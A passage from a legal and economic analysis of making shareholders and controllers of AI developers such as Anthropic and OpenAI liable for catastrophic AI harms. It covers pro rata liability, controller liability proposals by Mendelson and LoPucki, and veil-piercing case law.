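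Hansmann and Kraakman consider the fourth step harmless in itself because, if enough shareholders can pay, contracts that spread their risk among other investors make the rule easier to bear. Evasion then depends on whether unreachable investors could hold most of a risky company's shares. If they could buy only 40% of a developer, people who would have to pay must own the rest, and the share price would have to fall far enough to attract those buyers. The price would still reflect the danger, and the unreachable investors would pay less than their shares were worth to them.

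### Convertible notes and other substitutes for shares

A company could raise most of its money from securities that work like shares but are not legally shares. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares, and a warrant is a right to buy shares later. If only shareholders owe the excess damages, investors who hold only notes or warrants owe none of them.

Hansmann and Kraakman reply that these substitutes concentrate the same total liability on the remaining shares. For example, if Amazon kept its Anthropic notes instead of converting them, it would shift about $72bn of its liability in the worked example to the other shareholders, and the victims would lose only if those shareholders could not pay. Replacing 50% or even 90% of a large company's shares might therefore not reduce the total paid to victims, as long as enough shareholders with money remained. To evade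 the liability, the company would have to leave its shares with a tiny group of people without assets, which would destroy the public market in the shares and give the noteholders real control. Hansmann and Kraakman think a court would notice such a drastic change and treat the notes as shares.

Grundfest answered that companies would find it "trivially easy" to give a legitimate reason for issuing notes, which is that they were a cheaper source of money. Hansmann and Kraakman responded that a court would see that the notes were cheaper because victims would bear part of the cost. They also pointed to the US corporate income tax, which has given companies a reason to replace shares with debt for more than a century because they can deduct interest but not dividends. Companies still pay large dividends, and the tax still raises a great deal of money.

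This reply is weak when applied to AI developers' notes, because Hansmann and Kraakman would convert notes only when a company appears to have used them to avoid liability. The newsletter capefearadvisors reports in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Amazon invested $8bn in Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025. Shareholders had limited liability throughout that time, so Amazon didn't need notes to avoid liability. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), if Google's latest purchase took it above an agreed ownership threshold, it would receive fewer shares and a note for the remainder. A court would probably find no intention to evade liability in either case.

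A statute could avoid the question of intention by counting every convertible security as the shares it would become. There is a good economic case for this. Mowshowitz attributes an $80bn accounting loss at Anthropic to the rising value of its notes, and regards them as effectively converted already. The statute would also have to make developers publish the conversion terms. Nolan (2026) reported in June that Amazon and Anthropic had not disclosed theirs. Warrants are harder to count. The OpenAI Foundation's warrant pays out only if the share price rises more than tenfold, so counting it in full would make the Foundation liable for shares it may never receive. But ignoring warrants would encourage investors to ask for them instead of shares.

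In some cases Hansmann and Kraakman would treat ordinary debt as equity too, for example when directors who own no shares hold large amounts of the company's lowest-ranking debt. But in Spier's (2005) model of an entrepreneur who needs outside money for a business that might injure people, senior debt, which the company repays first, gave the entrepreneur better incentives to take precautions than junior debt or outside shares did. Making lenders liable weakened those incentives. The entrepreneur also borrowed more than was good for society, so the model does not support leaving debt alone entirely, but it does suggest that a statute should cover only convertible securities and the most blatant schemes.

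Supply contracts are a bigger gap. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists promises by Microsoft and Nvidia in November 2025 to invest up to $5bn and $10bn respectively in Anthropic, alongside a $30bn commitment involving Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. An investor that also sells computing power can profit from its shares or from the prices it charges. Pro rata liability would make charging higher prices more attractive, because a supplier isn't liable for its customer's torts merely because the customer pays it. An investor that supplied chips or cloud credits in exchange for shares could also ask for fewer shares and more cash. A statute could treat a contract that pays the supplier a percentage of the developer's profits as equity, but it could hardly treat fixed-price contracts the same way, because ordinary suppliers use them too.

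Developers also use special-purpose vehicles, which are companies set up for a single transaction. One bought Google chips and leases them to Anthropic. According to capefearadvisors, it has about $35bn of debt, of which the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29bn. If Anthropic harmed people, they could not seize the chips, because Anthropic does not own them. Pro rata liability deals with this reasonably well, because shareholders owe more when the developer has fewer assets of its own.

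### Owners with little to lose

Debt is a more serious threat to proportional liability when the remaining shares belong to someone who could never pay. Hansmann and Kraakman call such owners "high rollers" and quote a 1990 newspaper report about one. A Texas oil trader offered to own refiners' oil while it was in transit, for at least 20 cents a barrel. To keep his assets away from US courts, he would sell his American property and move to Switzerland.

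A high roller must be rich enough to attract lenders but too poor to pay a large judgment. Such a person must also accept a real chance of bankruptcy, know how to run the business, and be willing to own a company designed to leave its victims unpaid. Hansmann and Kraakman doubted that many such people could take over chemical or drug companies. Specialised factories are poor collateral, so lenders would expect the owner to provide much of the money. Hansmann and Kraakman were more concerned about businesses that use standard equipment, such as ships, trucks and hotels.

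AI developers fall between the two. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars, which few high rollers could raise. Adapting a downloadable model takes far less, and a small company can rent the chips. A large developer could also leave its most dangerous experiments to a small, separately owned company and buy the results once they looked safe. Hansmann and Kraakman worried that drug companies would do this with new medicines. They suggest direct safety regulation, compulsory insurance, or joint liability for the large company that benefits, such as an oil company that hires someone else's tanker. These remedies are reasonable, but they all go beyond proportional liability.

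### Funds that separate profits from liability

In Grundfest's second route, a bank creates a fund that owns only shares in one risky developer. The fund raises money by selling wealthy investors notes and options instead of shares, which could carry liability, so these investors receive the profits without becoming shareholders. After an accident, the fund owes its part of the excess damages but has nothing left to pay with.

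Hansmann and Kraakman argue that no court would accept a fund that existed only to avoid tort liability. The court could divide the fund's liability among its investors in proportion to what each had put in. If the fund owed $10bn, an investor who had supplied 5% of its money would owe $500m. US courts dealt with similar schemes by some bank shareholders before the 1930s, when shareholders in failed banks could owe money beyond their investment. Investors who expected a court to hold them liable would have no reason to buy into the fund.

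This is convincing for a fund with one purpose, but most funds have several. SoftBank, for example, invests in OpenAI through Vision Fund 2, which it did not create to evade proportional liability, since no such rule exists. Hansmann and Kraakman's rule, under which investors owe whatever their fund cannot pay, would cover such funds too if the statute applied it regardless of the fund's purpose. The statute would also need to specify who counts as the owner when a broker holds a customer's shares in the broker's own name, which Hansmann and Kraakman left open. It should treat the customer as the owner and require brokers and funds to record who their customers were on the liability date.

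Hansmann and Kraakman would also pass liability through employee share plans, so that companies could not use the plans as a shield. But many employees could not pay. The employee in the earlier example owed $8m and had little besides her worthless shares. US law protects pension savings and part of the value of a home from creditors, and she might have given some of her shares to a trust for her children years earlier. Courts can already undo transfers that people make to escape a debt they expect, and Hansmann and Kraakman would let creditors reach pension savings if people began to hide large sums in them. Even with both measures, a court could not collect the full $8m from an employee who had only $1m.

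### Small shareholders and the cost of collection

Leebron had already argued that collecting from the shareholders of public companies would nearly always cost more than it was worth. In a passage that Hansmann and Kraakman quote, he added that investors would expect this, so "the market would simply heavily discount the likelihood" of having to pay. If he was right, the rule would neither compensate victims nor change share prices. Leebron supported ending limited liability for subsidiaries, but Hansmann and Kraakman think the cost of collection was his main reason for keeping it for public companies.

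Grundfest made the same point about small American shareholders, relying on Alexander's estimates of the cost. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that her estimates assume separate proceedings under state law. They expect their single federal procedure to avoid much of that expense. The bankruptcy trustee could sell the smallest debts to a collection agency at a discount, and would not need to collect from every shareholder if the largest ones paid.

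Anthropic's share sale suggests that small investors would account for little of the total. The company sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, including extra shares that the underwriters bought (Anthropic, 2026). Individual investors could receive up to 20% of the offering, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). That is at most $18.7bn of shares, or less than 2% of the company. If none of those investors paid what they owed, the victims in the example would lose less than $16bn of the $800bn.

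Leebron's objection would be stronger if trustees routinely gave up on small debts. Wealthy investors would then have a reason to leave mutual funds and spread their shares across many small accounts. To prevent this, trustees would have to add up each person's accounts before deciding whom to pursue.

### Why the rule needs a federal statute

Hansmann and Kraakman originally suggested that a single state could adopt pro rata liability without waiting for Congress. Alexander argued in *Unlimited Shareholder Liability Through a Procedural Lens* (1992) that a state could not. Her objections still matter because a state that passed something like the Future of Life Institute's model bill might want to extend it to shareholders. Suppose Illinois did so, and an AI accident there bankrupted a developer incorporated in Delaware, as Anthropic is. One of the developer's shareholders lives in Massachusetts.

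The first obstacle is choice of law. Courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a company's internal affairs, such as how its shareholders vote. Alexander argued that shareholder liability is also an internal affair, so Delaware's limited liability would protect the Massachusetts shareholder. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that injuring a stranger is not an internal affair. If it were, Delaware could attract companies by capping their liability for any tort at $5,000, at the expense of victims in other states. They also cite Supreme Court decisions from 1901 and 1914 that let California apply its own rule of proportional liability to shareholders of companies from other states. Alexander read those cases more narrowly, as involving shareholders who had accepted California law. Hansmann and Kraakman dispute her reading, but concede that the limits of a state's power over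 companies incorporated elsewhere are not well settled.

Personal jurisdiction is the second obstacle. Under the Constitution, a state court can bind only people who have a sufficient connection with the state, and Alexander argued that owning shares in a company that does business there is not enough. She relied partly on a 1980 case in which the Supreme Court held that Oklahoma courts had no jurisdiction over a New York car dealer after a car it had sold crashed in Oklahoma. Hansmann and Kraakman see three important differences. Shareholders still own the business that did the harm, but the dealer no longer owned the car. The company defends its shareholders for them, so they would not have to defend themselves far from home, as the dealer would have. And the victims of an Illinois accident would mostly live in Illinois, while the people suing the dealer were New Yorkers driving through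 Oklahoma. Hansmann and Kraakman add that an Illinois court can already destroy a shareholder's entire investment by bankrupting the company, wherever the shareholder lives.

Alexander's remaining concern was the shareholders' right to contest the judgment. Hansmann and Kraakman's exception for shareholders whom the company represented badly could matter at an AI developer. Amazon would not want Anthropic's lawyers alone to decide how to defend a case that might cost Amazon $117bn. It could argue that the founders who control the company have different interests, because they would owe nothing for the share that gives them control. If a court accepted this argument, it would have to let the largest shareholders defend themselves, which would make the main case slower and more expensive.

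A federal statute would remove most of these obstacles, and Alexander described one that she thought constitutional. Hansmann and Kraakman agree that federal legislation is the better course, though they admit that getting it through Congress would not be easy. Such a statute would make shareholders directly liable for the unpaid part of the judgment and put all the claims from a disaster before one court. The case for a federal law is stronger for AI than it was for chemical plants, since one model could injure people in all fifty states on the same day.

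### Foreign shareholders and the 60% rule

Hansmann and Kraakman regard foreign shareholders as the hardest part of Grundfest's argument to answer. If a shareholder keeps her assets abroad and her country's courts refuse to enforce an American judgment, no change in American law can make her pay.

Their answer is to limit how much of a risky company such people can own. The government would identify dangerous industries by broad category. Companies in those industries would need at least 60% of their shareholders to be:

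- US residents;
- institutions with substantial assets in the United States;
- individuals or well-funded institutions from countries that have agreed by treaty to let US courts decide these claims.

Hansmann and Kraakman call the 60% figure arbitrary and say that 50% or 80% might be better. A company could avoid the requirement by buying liability insurance, but they would set the required coverage so high that almost every company would prefer to comply. Foreigners could still invest as much as they liked through a well-funded institution that US courts could reach.

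In the worked example, the precaution would still be worth buying if only the holders of 60% of the shares paid in full. Shareholders had to supply the missing $300bn, or 37.5% of the excess damages, and these holders would supply $480bn. The victims would still go without the other $320bn.

To reduce that shortfall, Hansmann and Kraakman suggest that when foreigners own between about 20% and 40% of a company, the reachable shareholders might owe all the excess damages. If 40% of the shares were out of reach, Amazon's bill would rise from $117bn to about $195bn. Companies could compensate their reachable shareholders with larger dividends. But each shareholder's bill would again depend on who owned the other shares, which pro rata liability was meant to prevent.

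Grundfest objected that the 60% rule might break treaties that promise foreign companies equal treatment, and that foreigners could avoid it by setting up an American fund to hold the shares. Hansmann and Kraakman reply to the first objection that the rule only takes away an unfair advantage, and to the second that a fund should count as American only to the extent that its owners are. The second reply is stronger, because a treaty partner might not agree about what is unfair. LoPucki would instead bar people who ignore liability judgments from doing business in the United States, as part of a different rule aimed at controllers.

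Sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of governments, greatly enlarge the pool of foreign money. US law gives foreign governments and their agencies immunity from many lawsuits, with an exception for commercial activity. A statute should state that owning shares in a developer falls within that exception. Many of these funds hold large investments in the United States that a court could seize, so they would often be easier to collect from than a wealthy individual abroad.

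### How much of the money is out of reach

No reliable public total exists for the foreign-owned part of either Anthropic or OpenAI. OpenAI's full list of shareholders is not public because the company filed the papers for its planned listing confidentially, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). The known stakes still allow a rough estimate. The table assumes that the developer in the example had the same shareholders as OpenAI did after its February funding round, and that the existing shareholders bought and sold nothing else.

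| Shareholder | Approximate stake | Share of the $800bn | Main difficulty in collecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 23.5% | $188bn | Size of the bill |
| OpenAI Foundation | 22.6% | $181bn | Much of its wealth is in OpenAI shares |
| SoftBank | 13% | $104bn | Japanese company that borrowed to invest |
| Amazon | 6% | $48bn | None obvious |
| Nvidia | 3.6% | $29bn | Its own shares would probably fall |
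| Employees and others | 31.3% | $250bn | Unknown mixture of owners |

OpenAI would almost certainly satisfy the 60% rule, since the four American organisations in the table own nearly 56%. But the rule depends on where most shareholders live, so the Foundation would count towards the 60% even if the accident had left it unable to pay. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia would owe $265bn of the $300bn needed to make the precaution worthwhile. SoftBank or the remaining shareholders would have to pay the other $35bn or so, and it seems likely but not certain that they would.

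Less is known about foreign ownership of Anthropic. AllMind names GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund, as one of two lead investors in a $30bn funding round in February. The whole round bought about 7.9% of the company, so GIC bought less than that. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* adds the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix, and an arm of Taiwan's TSMC joined the private sale in November. All of them have business or investments in the United States that they would not want to lose. Counting Amazon's convertible notes as shares would raise the combined bill for Amazon and Google from $224bn to about $285bn.

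Shareholders can also become unable to pay without trying to evade liability. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested in Anthropic in 2021 and then collapsed. According to Augment, its bankruptcy estate held roughly 8% of Anthropic until it sold the stake in 2024 for a reported $884m. A shareholder with 8% would owe $64bn in the example. FTX's estate was already before a US court, so jurisdiction would not have been an obstacle, but the victims would have had to compete with FTX's other creditors.

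The remaining gap is a developer that is itself foreign. If its home country did not recognise shareholder liability, Hansmann and Kraakman would let the United States bar the developer from certain kinds of business or require it to have insurance first. That could work against a company that sells American customers access to its model, but it would have little effect on one that publishes a model for anyone to download and sells nothing in the United States. American victims would, however, struggle to collect from such a developer as well as from its shareholders.

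## Liability for those who control the company

Pro rata liability is hard to collect partly because so many people would owe it. In 2002 Mendelson proposed that if a company could not pay for its torts, any shareholder with the capacity to control it would owe all the excess damages. If several shareholders had that capacity, they would be jointly and severally liable. All other shareholders would keep limited liability, so they could go on buying small stakes in many companies without watching any of them closely.

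A controller with 60% of the shares would owe 60% of the excess damages under pro rata liability and 100% under Mendelson's rule. She would make controllers liable for the full amount because she thinks that they make companies more dangerous and that proportional liability would not stop them.

### Why controllers take more risk

Limited liability encourages shareholders to gamble, but managers tend to be more cautious because they would lose their jobs in a bankruptcy and cannot spread their careers across many companies. Managers can act on that caution when shareholders are small and scattered, but a controlling shareholder can overrule them. It knows the company's plans, chooses the directors, and can promise a loyal manager another post if the gamble fails.

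The contrast may be smaller at AI developers. Senior staff whose employer went bankrupt could probably find new jobs quickly, so managers might be less cautious than those at a chemical company, even when the developer has no controller.

Controllers can also take assets out of a company before anyone sues. Mendelson describes a parent company that took 33 of its subsidiary's 40 acres as a dividend, leaving the subsidiary only the land under its New Jersey mercury plant. She thinks victims would rarely persuade a court to undo such a transfer unless the company had known of a specific lawsuit. The danger is greater with a profitable subsidiary than with the leading AI developers, which currently take in far more money from investors than they pay out.

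Her main objection to pro rata liability is that controllers receive more than their share of the benefits. For example, if Ford controlled Hertz, it could have Hertz buy Ford cars, and Hertz's other shareholders would get none of Ford's profit on the sales. Buyers often pay 30% to 40% above the market price for controlling shares, which suggests that control itself is valuable.

Suppose a cloud company owns 60% of an AI developer. A new model would earn the developer's shareholders $3bn after the developer paid what damages it could, and would earn the cloud company another $2bn through its own business. The expected damages beyond what the developer could pay are $6bn, so the model would cost society $1bn on average.

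| Cloud company's expected result | Limited liability | Pro rata liability | Controller liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the developer's profit | $1.8bn | $1.8bn | $1.8bn |
| Gain in its own business | $2bn | $2bn | $2bn |
| Excess damages it pays | $0 | –$3.6bn | –$6bn |
| Total | $3.8bn | $0.2bn | –$2.2bn |

Pro rata liability removes most of the cloud company's gain, but the company still wants the model. Only controller liability would lead it to refuse.

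Controller liability can also block socially beneficial projects. If the expected excess damages were $4bn, the model would benefit society by $1bn, but the cloud company would lose $0.2bn and refuse the project. Mendelson argues that the controller would make the company buy insurance or hold more capital, so all the shareholders would share the cost and the distortion would disappear. She concedes that this fails for risks nobody will insure. Nobody would probably insure an AI accident costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

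How much this matters depends on the size of the controller's extra benefits, which Mendelson did not measure. Buyers may pay a premium for controlling shares partly because they plan to manage the company better, which would benefit every shareholder.

She also expected victims to collect too little under pro rata liability. If one shareholder owned 51% of a company and thousands of people owned the rest, victims might collect 51% of the damages from that shareholder and not pursue the others. This objection is weaker for the largest AI developers, where a few investors would owe much of the damages.

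### Which shareholders have the capacity to control

A majority shareholder would always count as controlling the company, even if it never used its power. Below 50%, a court would look at the facts, especially who chooses the directors and who takes part in major decisions. Mendelson cites two rules of thumb. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that drafts model legal principles, presumes control above 25% of the votes. The Securities and Exchange Commission has noted a common belief that 20% is usually enough in a company with many shareholders.

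She would not make either figure a fixed threshold. A shareholder with 34% may run the company if nobody else has more than 0.5%, while one with 36% may have no power if another shareholder has 64%. A pension fund with 8% would not become a controller by casting the deciding vote for one director, nor would a chief executive become one by owning a few shares as part of her pay.

A group of shareholders who act together can qualify as controlling the company. Dow Chemical and Corning each owned half of Dow Corning, which made silicone breast implants and filed for bankruptcy in 1995 after thousands of women sued. Its board consisted entirely of the two parents' current and former directors and officers. Courts refused to pierce the veil, but Mendelson's proposal would have made both parents liable for whatever Dow Corning could not pay.

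Such a flexible test would leave some large shareholders unsure whether they were liable. Mendelson acknowledges a discouraging precedent, the 1990 case *United States v. Fleet Factors*, in which a federal appeals court held that a lender could owe the cost of cleaning up a borrower's toxic waste if the lender had the "capacity to influence" the borrower's operations. Banks protested that ordinary loan terms might make them liable, and Congress reversed the rule in 1996. Mendelson replies that her test is narrower because it covers only people whose power comes from owning shares. Judges also have experience with similar questions, since securities law already makes those who control a company liable for some of its violations.

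### LoPucki's Controller Liability Statute

LoPucki's 2026 article builds on Mendelson's proposal but changes who would be liable. Under his federal Controller Liability Statute, liability would depend on actual control, not the capacity for it, and would extend to people who control a company without owning shares. Someone who ran a developer through a management contract could therefore be liable, while a majority shareholder who did not exercise control might not be.

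A rule based on actual control gives a parent company a reason to know as little as possible about its subsidiary's safety, and Mendelson's broader test is better in that respect. LoPucki's test is better at catching people who arrange to hold power without shares. But it gives up Mendelson's main answer to the *Fleet Factors* problem, so a lender or supplier with strong contractual rights could not be sure that it was safe from liability.

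They also differ on when to identify the controller. Mendelson favours an occurrence rule, while LoPucki would hold liable whoever controlled the company at the time of the wrongful act. In the earlier power-grid example, suppose the founder had sold control after the model's release but before the attack. If a court treated the attack as the occurrence, Mendelson's rule would make the buyer liable. LoPucki's would make the founder liable, provided the wrongful act was the release. LoPucki's rule suits AI better because it puts liability on the person who could have stopped the release, even if that person later sells control. If the model ran only on the developer's servers, however, a court might find that keeping it available was a further wrongful act by the buyer.

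LoPucki argues that victims could usually enforce controller liability in one lawsuit, whereas pro rata liability would take thousands. Hansmann and Kraakman's bankruptcy procedure would narrow that gap. The single lawsuit could also be long, because everyone with some influence over the developer would argue that somebody else controlled it.

Much of his proposal concerns controllers who live abroad or keep their money there. Such controllers already pose a problem in ordinary company disputes. The European Corporate Governance Institute describes a case in which a minority shareholder of Profounda, a Delaware company, sued its directors and its Canadian controller for breach of their duties. The Delaware court dismissed the claim against the controller because it had no jurisdiction. Directors and officers of Delaware companies consent to the jurisdiction of the state's courts by taking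 the job, but shareholders do not consent by controlling a company.

LoPucki would close this gap by making consent to US jurisdiction a condition of doing business in the United States, so that US courts would decide the claims. Controllers who left a judgment unpaid, or relied on foreign law to escape one, could no longer do business in the country, and the US government would impose diplomatic sanctions on countries that shielded them.

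Consent is the most useful part of this plan. It would spare victims an argument over jurisdiction, and many foreign courts are more willing to enforce a judgment against someone who agreed to the authority of the court that issued it. Exclusion would work well against a company such as SoftBank, if it ever controlled a developer, because SoftBank would want to keep investing in the United States. But exclusion can cost a controller no more than its future American business is worth. Someone facing an $800bn bill might prefer to leave, and a person who planned to own one risky company and then retire abroad would lose little by being excluded.

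LoPucki's list of technologies that could cause ever larger disasters begins with artificial intelligence, followed by cyber-warfare, virus laboratories, space littering, abandoned oil and gas wells, and climate manipulation. He predicts that the companies involved will, "by design", be neither able nor willing to pay for the damage. This is a reasonable worry about a small company set up to run a dangerous experiment, but it does not describe a developer as well funded as Anthropic.

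### Who controls the AI developers

Both proposals work best when the same person has the power, the profits and enough money to pay. Some AI developers fit that description, but Anthropic and OpenAI divide these among different people. The table applies the two tests to the leading developers, assuming an accident has left excess damages of $800bn.

| Possible controller | Capacity to control (Mendelson) | Actual control (LoPucki) | Ability to pay |
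|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, if Google DeepMind is a separate subsidiary | Yes | Yes, if it directs the laboratory | High |
| Musk at SpaceX | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |
| OpenAI Foundation | Probably | Depends on how it uses its power | Low |
| Anthropic's co-founders | Probably, as a group | Probably, as a group | Low for a bill this large |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Arguable | Doubtful | Almost none |
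| Amazon, Google and Microsoft as minority investors | Probably not | Not without further powers | High |

Alphabet is the easiest case because, as Google DeepMind's only shareholder, it would owe the full excess damages under either controller rule, just as it would under pro rata liability. The rules differ if Alphabet could not pay. Mendelson's rule would then reach only the shareholders who could control Alphabet, most likely the founders with extra votes, and the index funds would owe nothing.

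Musk founded SpaceX, runs it, and holds most of its votes through shares with extra voting rights, so he would owe the full $800bn under both rules, however much of the equity he owned. But much of his fortune is in SpaceX and Tesla shares. If the accident ruined SpaceX, he would lose the value of his SpaceX shares even under limited liability, so controller liability would put only the rest of his wealth at additional risk.

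Bankruptcy also limits how much an individual has to pay. *Private Equity's Abuse of Limited Liability*, a post on the bankruptcy-law blog Credit Slips, gives the example of an investor with $5bn who owes $20bn. He could file for bankruptcy, keep his home and a few other protected assets, give the rest to his creditors and owe nothing more. The threat of losing almost everything could still make a founder more careful, but the threat would be the same whether an accident did $300bn or $10tn of harm.

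Mendelson's test would probably cover the OpenAI Foundation, because it has a large stake in OpenAI's business and the power to choose its board. The Foundation might argue that this power comes from OpenAI's founding documents and not from its shares. Under LoPucki's rule, that distinction would be irrelevant, and liability would depend on whether the Foundation had used its power or had left the business to the directors and managers.

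Either way, victims might recover very little, because much of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI itself. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, which would together owe $265bn under pro rata liability, would probably owe nothing. The owners would then have far too little at stake to justify buying the $3bn safety precaution.

**Anthropic's founders and its trust.** The company through which Anthropic's seven co-founders hold their controlling Class F share may have few assets of its own, so a useful statute would have to reach the founders themselves, as LoPucki's is meant to. One founder may not control that company alone, but Mendelson's treatment of Dow Corning suggests that a court could count the seven as a group if they acted together.

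On a literal reading of Mendelson's test, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have the capacity to control Anthropic because it can elect most of the board. LoPucki's test would probably not cover the trust, because the founders and employees can apparently overrule it if they act together, and choosing directors is not the same as telling them what to do.

Mendelson's reasons for holding controllers liable don't apply to the trust either. She worried about controllers who profit from risk, but the trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. They could pay almost nothing towards $800bn, and people would hesitate to become trustees if they could lose their savings. A statute should therefore exempt bodies that have voting power but no claim on profits, unless they personally direct a wrongful act. The exemption should not cover the founders' Class F share, because the founders can also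 profit from their ordinary shares.

**A cloud partner with contractual vetoes**

Amazon and Google have no general voting rights at Anthropic. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI would exceed the 20% rule of thumb for control if all its shares carried votes, but the OpenAI Foundation chooses all the directors. None of the three investors appears to be a controller through its shares alone.

Contracts could give a minority shareholder some control over an AI developer. Suppose a cloud company with a 23% stake could veto a merger, a new share issue or a move to another cloud provider. These vetoes would let it block a few decisions but not run the developer, and many minority investors have such vetoes to protect themselves. Under Mendelson's test, a veto attached to the shares would be evidence of control, but one in a supply contract would be weaker evidence. Under LoPucki's test, a court could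 consider both.

A more difficult case is a cloud company that could refuse to supply computing capacity for a new model until it had approved the safety tests. If the company used that power to demand an early release, there would be a good argument for treating it as the controller at the time of the wrongful act. If it used the power only to delay unsafe models, holding it liable would punish it for being careful. Courts applying either rule should therefore distinguish between the power to order a release and the power to prevent one.

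Mendelson's argument about extra benefits applies well to Amazon and Google. Anthropic's computing contracts bring them income that its other shareholders do not receive, so they may want faster growth than an ordinary shareholder would. But they would probably avoid controller liability because they lack votes, even though they have far more money than the people who control Anthropic.

### The Stop Wall Street Looting Act

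Congress has considered controller liability for private equity firms, which buy and run companies using outside investors' money and a lot of borrowed money. The Stop Wall Street Looting Act would make private equity funds and those who run them liable for the debts of companies they control. The outside investors, known as limited partners, would keep limited liability as long as they stayed passive.

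The *Stop Wall Street Looting Act*'s definition of control has become much broader. The 2021 version set the threshold at 20% of the votes, according to *Stop Looting the Bankruptcy Code* (2021), a critical review by the law firm Ropes & Gray. The 2024 text (U.S. Congress) lowered it to 5%. It also covered anyone who operated the company under a management agreement or could otherwise direct its actions, which resembles LoPucki's inclusion of controllers without shares. According to a summary from Senator Warren's office, a company could not agree to reimburse the fund for these liabilities.

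Unlike Mendelson's proposal, the bill covers loans and other contract debts as well as torts. Ropes & Gray objected that the bill would make shareholders guarantors of nearly everything their companies owed. This criticism is fair for debts to lenders, but much weaker for compensation owed to people the company injures.

Credit Slips defended the original bill by arguing that private equity combines limited liability with control and unusually heavy borrowing. A fund may put up only 20% to 40% of a company's price, and the company itself borrows the rest. The firm that manages the fund contributes little of the fund's money but takes a much larger share of the profit. This reasoning does not extend easily to the big investors in AI developers, most of which do not control the developer or make it borrow to pay for their shares.

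Senator Elizabeth Warren first introduced the bill in 2019, and it has never become law. The 2024 Senate version died in committee, according to LegiScan's tracking page, *Stop Wall Street Looting Act* (2024). Warren and six other senators reintroduced it on 24 September 2026, as Almazora (2026) reported in *Private equity faces challenge from Warren's revived Stop Wall Street Looting Act*, and three members of the House are leading a companion bill. All of them are Democrats except Bernie Sanders, an independent. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

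Even if the bill passed with its 2024 definitions, it would do little about AI developers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Musk and the OpenAI Foundation are not private funds. The 2024 text also exempted venture capital funds, which often back young technology companies. SoftBank's Vision Fund 2 is a possible exception. If it counted as a private fund and had bought more than 5% of OpenAI's votes, it could be liable for all of OpenAI's debts, even though the OpenAI Foundation chooses the directors.

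## Veil piercing and enterprise liability

Courts can already hold some controlling shareholders liable without a new statute. When a court pierces the veil, the shareholder owes all of the company's unpaid debt, whatever the size of its stake. This resembles Mendelson's proposal, except that the court also requires proof that the shareholder abused the corporate form.

### What a claimant must prove

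The wording of the test varies between states. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), set out Florida's version, which is typical. The claimant must show that:

- the shareholder dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence and was the shareholder's alter ego;
- the shareholder used the corporate form fraudulently or for an improper purpose;
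- this misuse injured the claimant.

To decide whether an owner dominates a company, courts look for signs that the owner treats the company's money as its own, keeps no separate records, or provides cash only when the company has a bill to pay. Owning all the shares and choosing all the directors is not enough, because every parent of a wholly owned subsidiary has that much control.

Misuse is usually harder to prove. Suppose a developer recklessly releases a model that shuts down a power grid. The company may have committed a serious tort, but to hold its owner liable, the victims must show that the owner misused the company itself, perhaps by emptying its bank account or setting it up to cheat creditors. Florida courts require the misuse to be intentional.

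Victims of a catastrophe would most naturally complain that the owners had put too little money into the company, but that complaint rarely succeeds on its own. In the best-known case, *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi ran a man over. The taxi belonged to a company that owned two cabs and carried the legal minimum of $10,000 of liability insurance on each. Carlton held shares in ten such companies, and the injured man alleged that they shared their finances, supplies, repairs, employees and garages. New York's highest court dismissed the claim against Carlton personally. It reasoned that the legislature had set the insurance minimum and should raise it if $10,000 was too little.

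Judge Keating dissented because he thought that an owner who deliberately gave a taxi company too little money to pay for the accidents it was bound to have, while taking out its profits, should be personally liable for those accidents. The injured man later amended his complaint to allege that Carlton had been running the cabs as his personal business, and the courts allowed that version to proceed.

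A federal appeals court was even more protective of a parent in *Radaszewski v. Telecom Corp.* (1992). A trucking subsidiary had hardly any capital but carried $11m of liability insurance. One of its insurers failed after an accident, which left most of the cover worthless to the injured motorcyclist. The court still refused to pierce the veil, because buying the insurance was a responsible way to provide for accidents.

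AI developers face no legal minimum like Carlton's, so their owners could not claim to have met one, but they would not have broken one either. A court would have to decide for itself how much money a company needs before it trains a dangerous model. Judges have been reluctant to make that kind of judgement even for taxi companies.

### How often courts pierce the veil

Thompson (1991), in *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, made the first large count of American cases. He collected 1,583 decisions up to 1985 and found that courts pierced the veil in 40% of them. *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* (2015) applied his method to a sample of 198 decisions from 2006 to 2014 and added two earlier samples, for a total of 662 decisions after 1985.

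| Type of claim or shareholder | Thompson, up to 1985 | *If the Veil Doesn't Fit*, 1986–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 40% of 1,583 | 32% of 662 |
| Contract claims | 42% of 779 | 31% of 308 |
| Tort claims | 31% of 226 | 21% of 100 |
| One individual shareholder | 50% of 276 | 39% of 199 |
| Two or three individuals | 46% of 238 | 49% of 138 |
| More than three, but no public market | 35% of 263 | 21% of 179 |
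| Parent company | 37% of 386 | 20% of 142 |
| Sister company | 42% of 183 | 35% of 40 |
| Public shareholders | 0 of 9 | 0 of 13 |

The tort figures surprised most lawyers. Easterbrook and Fischel, among others, had expected courts to favour tort claimants, because only contract creditors choose to deal with the company. Part of the explanation is that about two-thirds of the tort claims in Thompson's sample were against corporate shareholders, which courts hold liable less often than individual shareholders.

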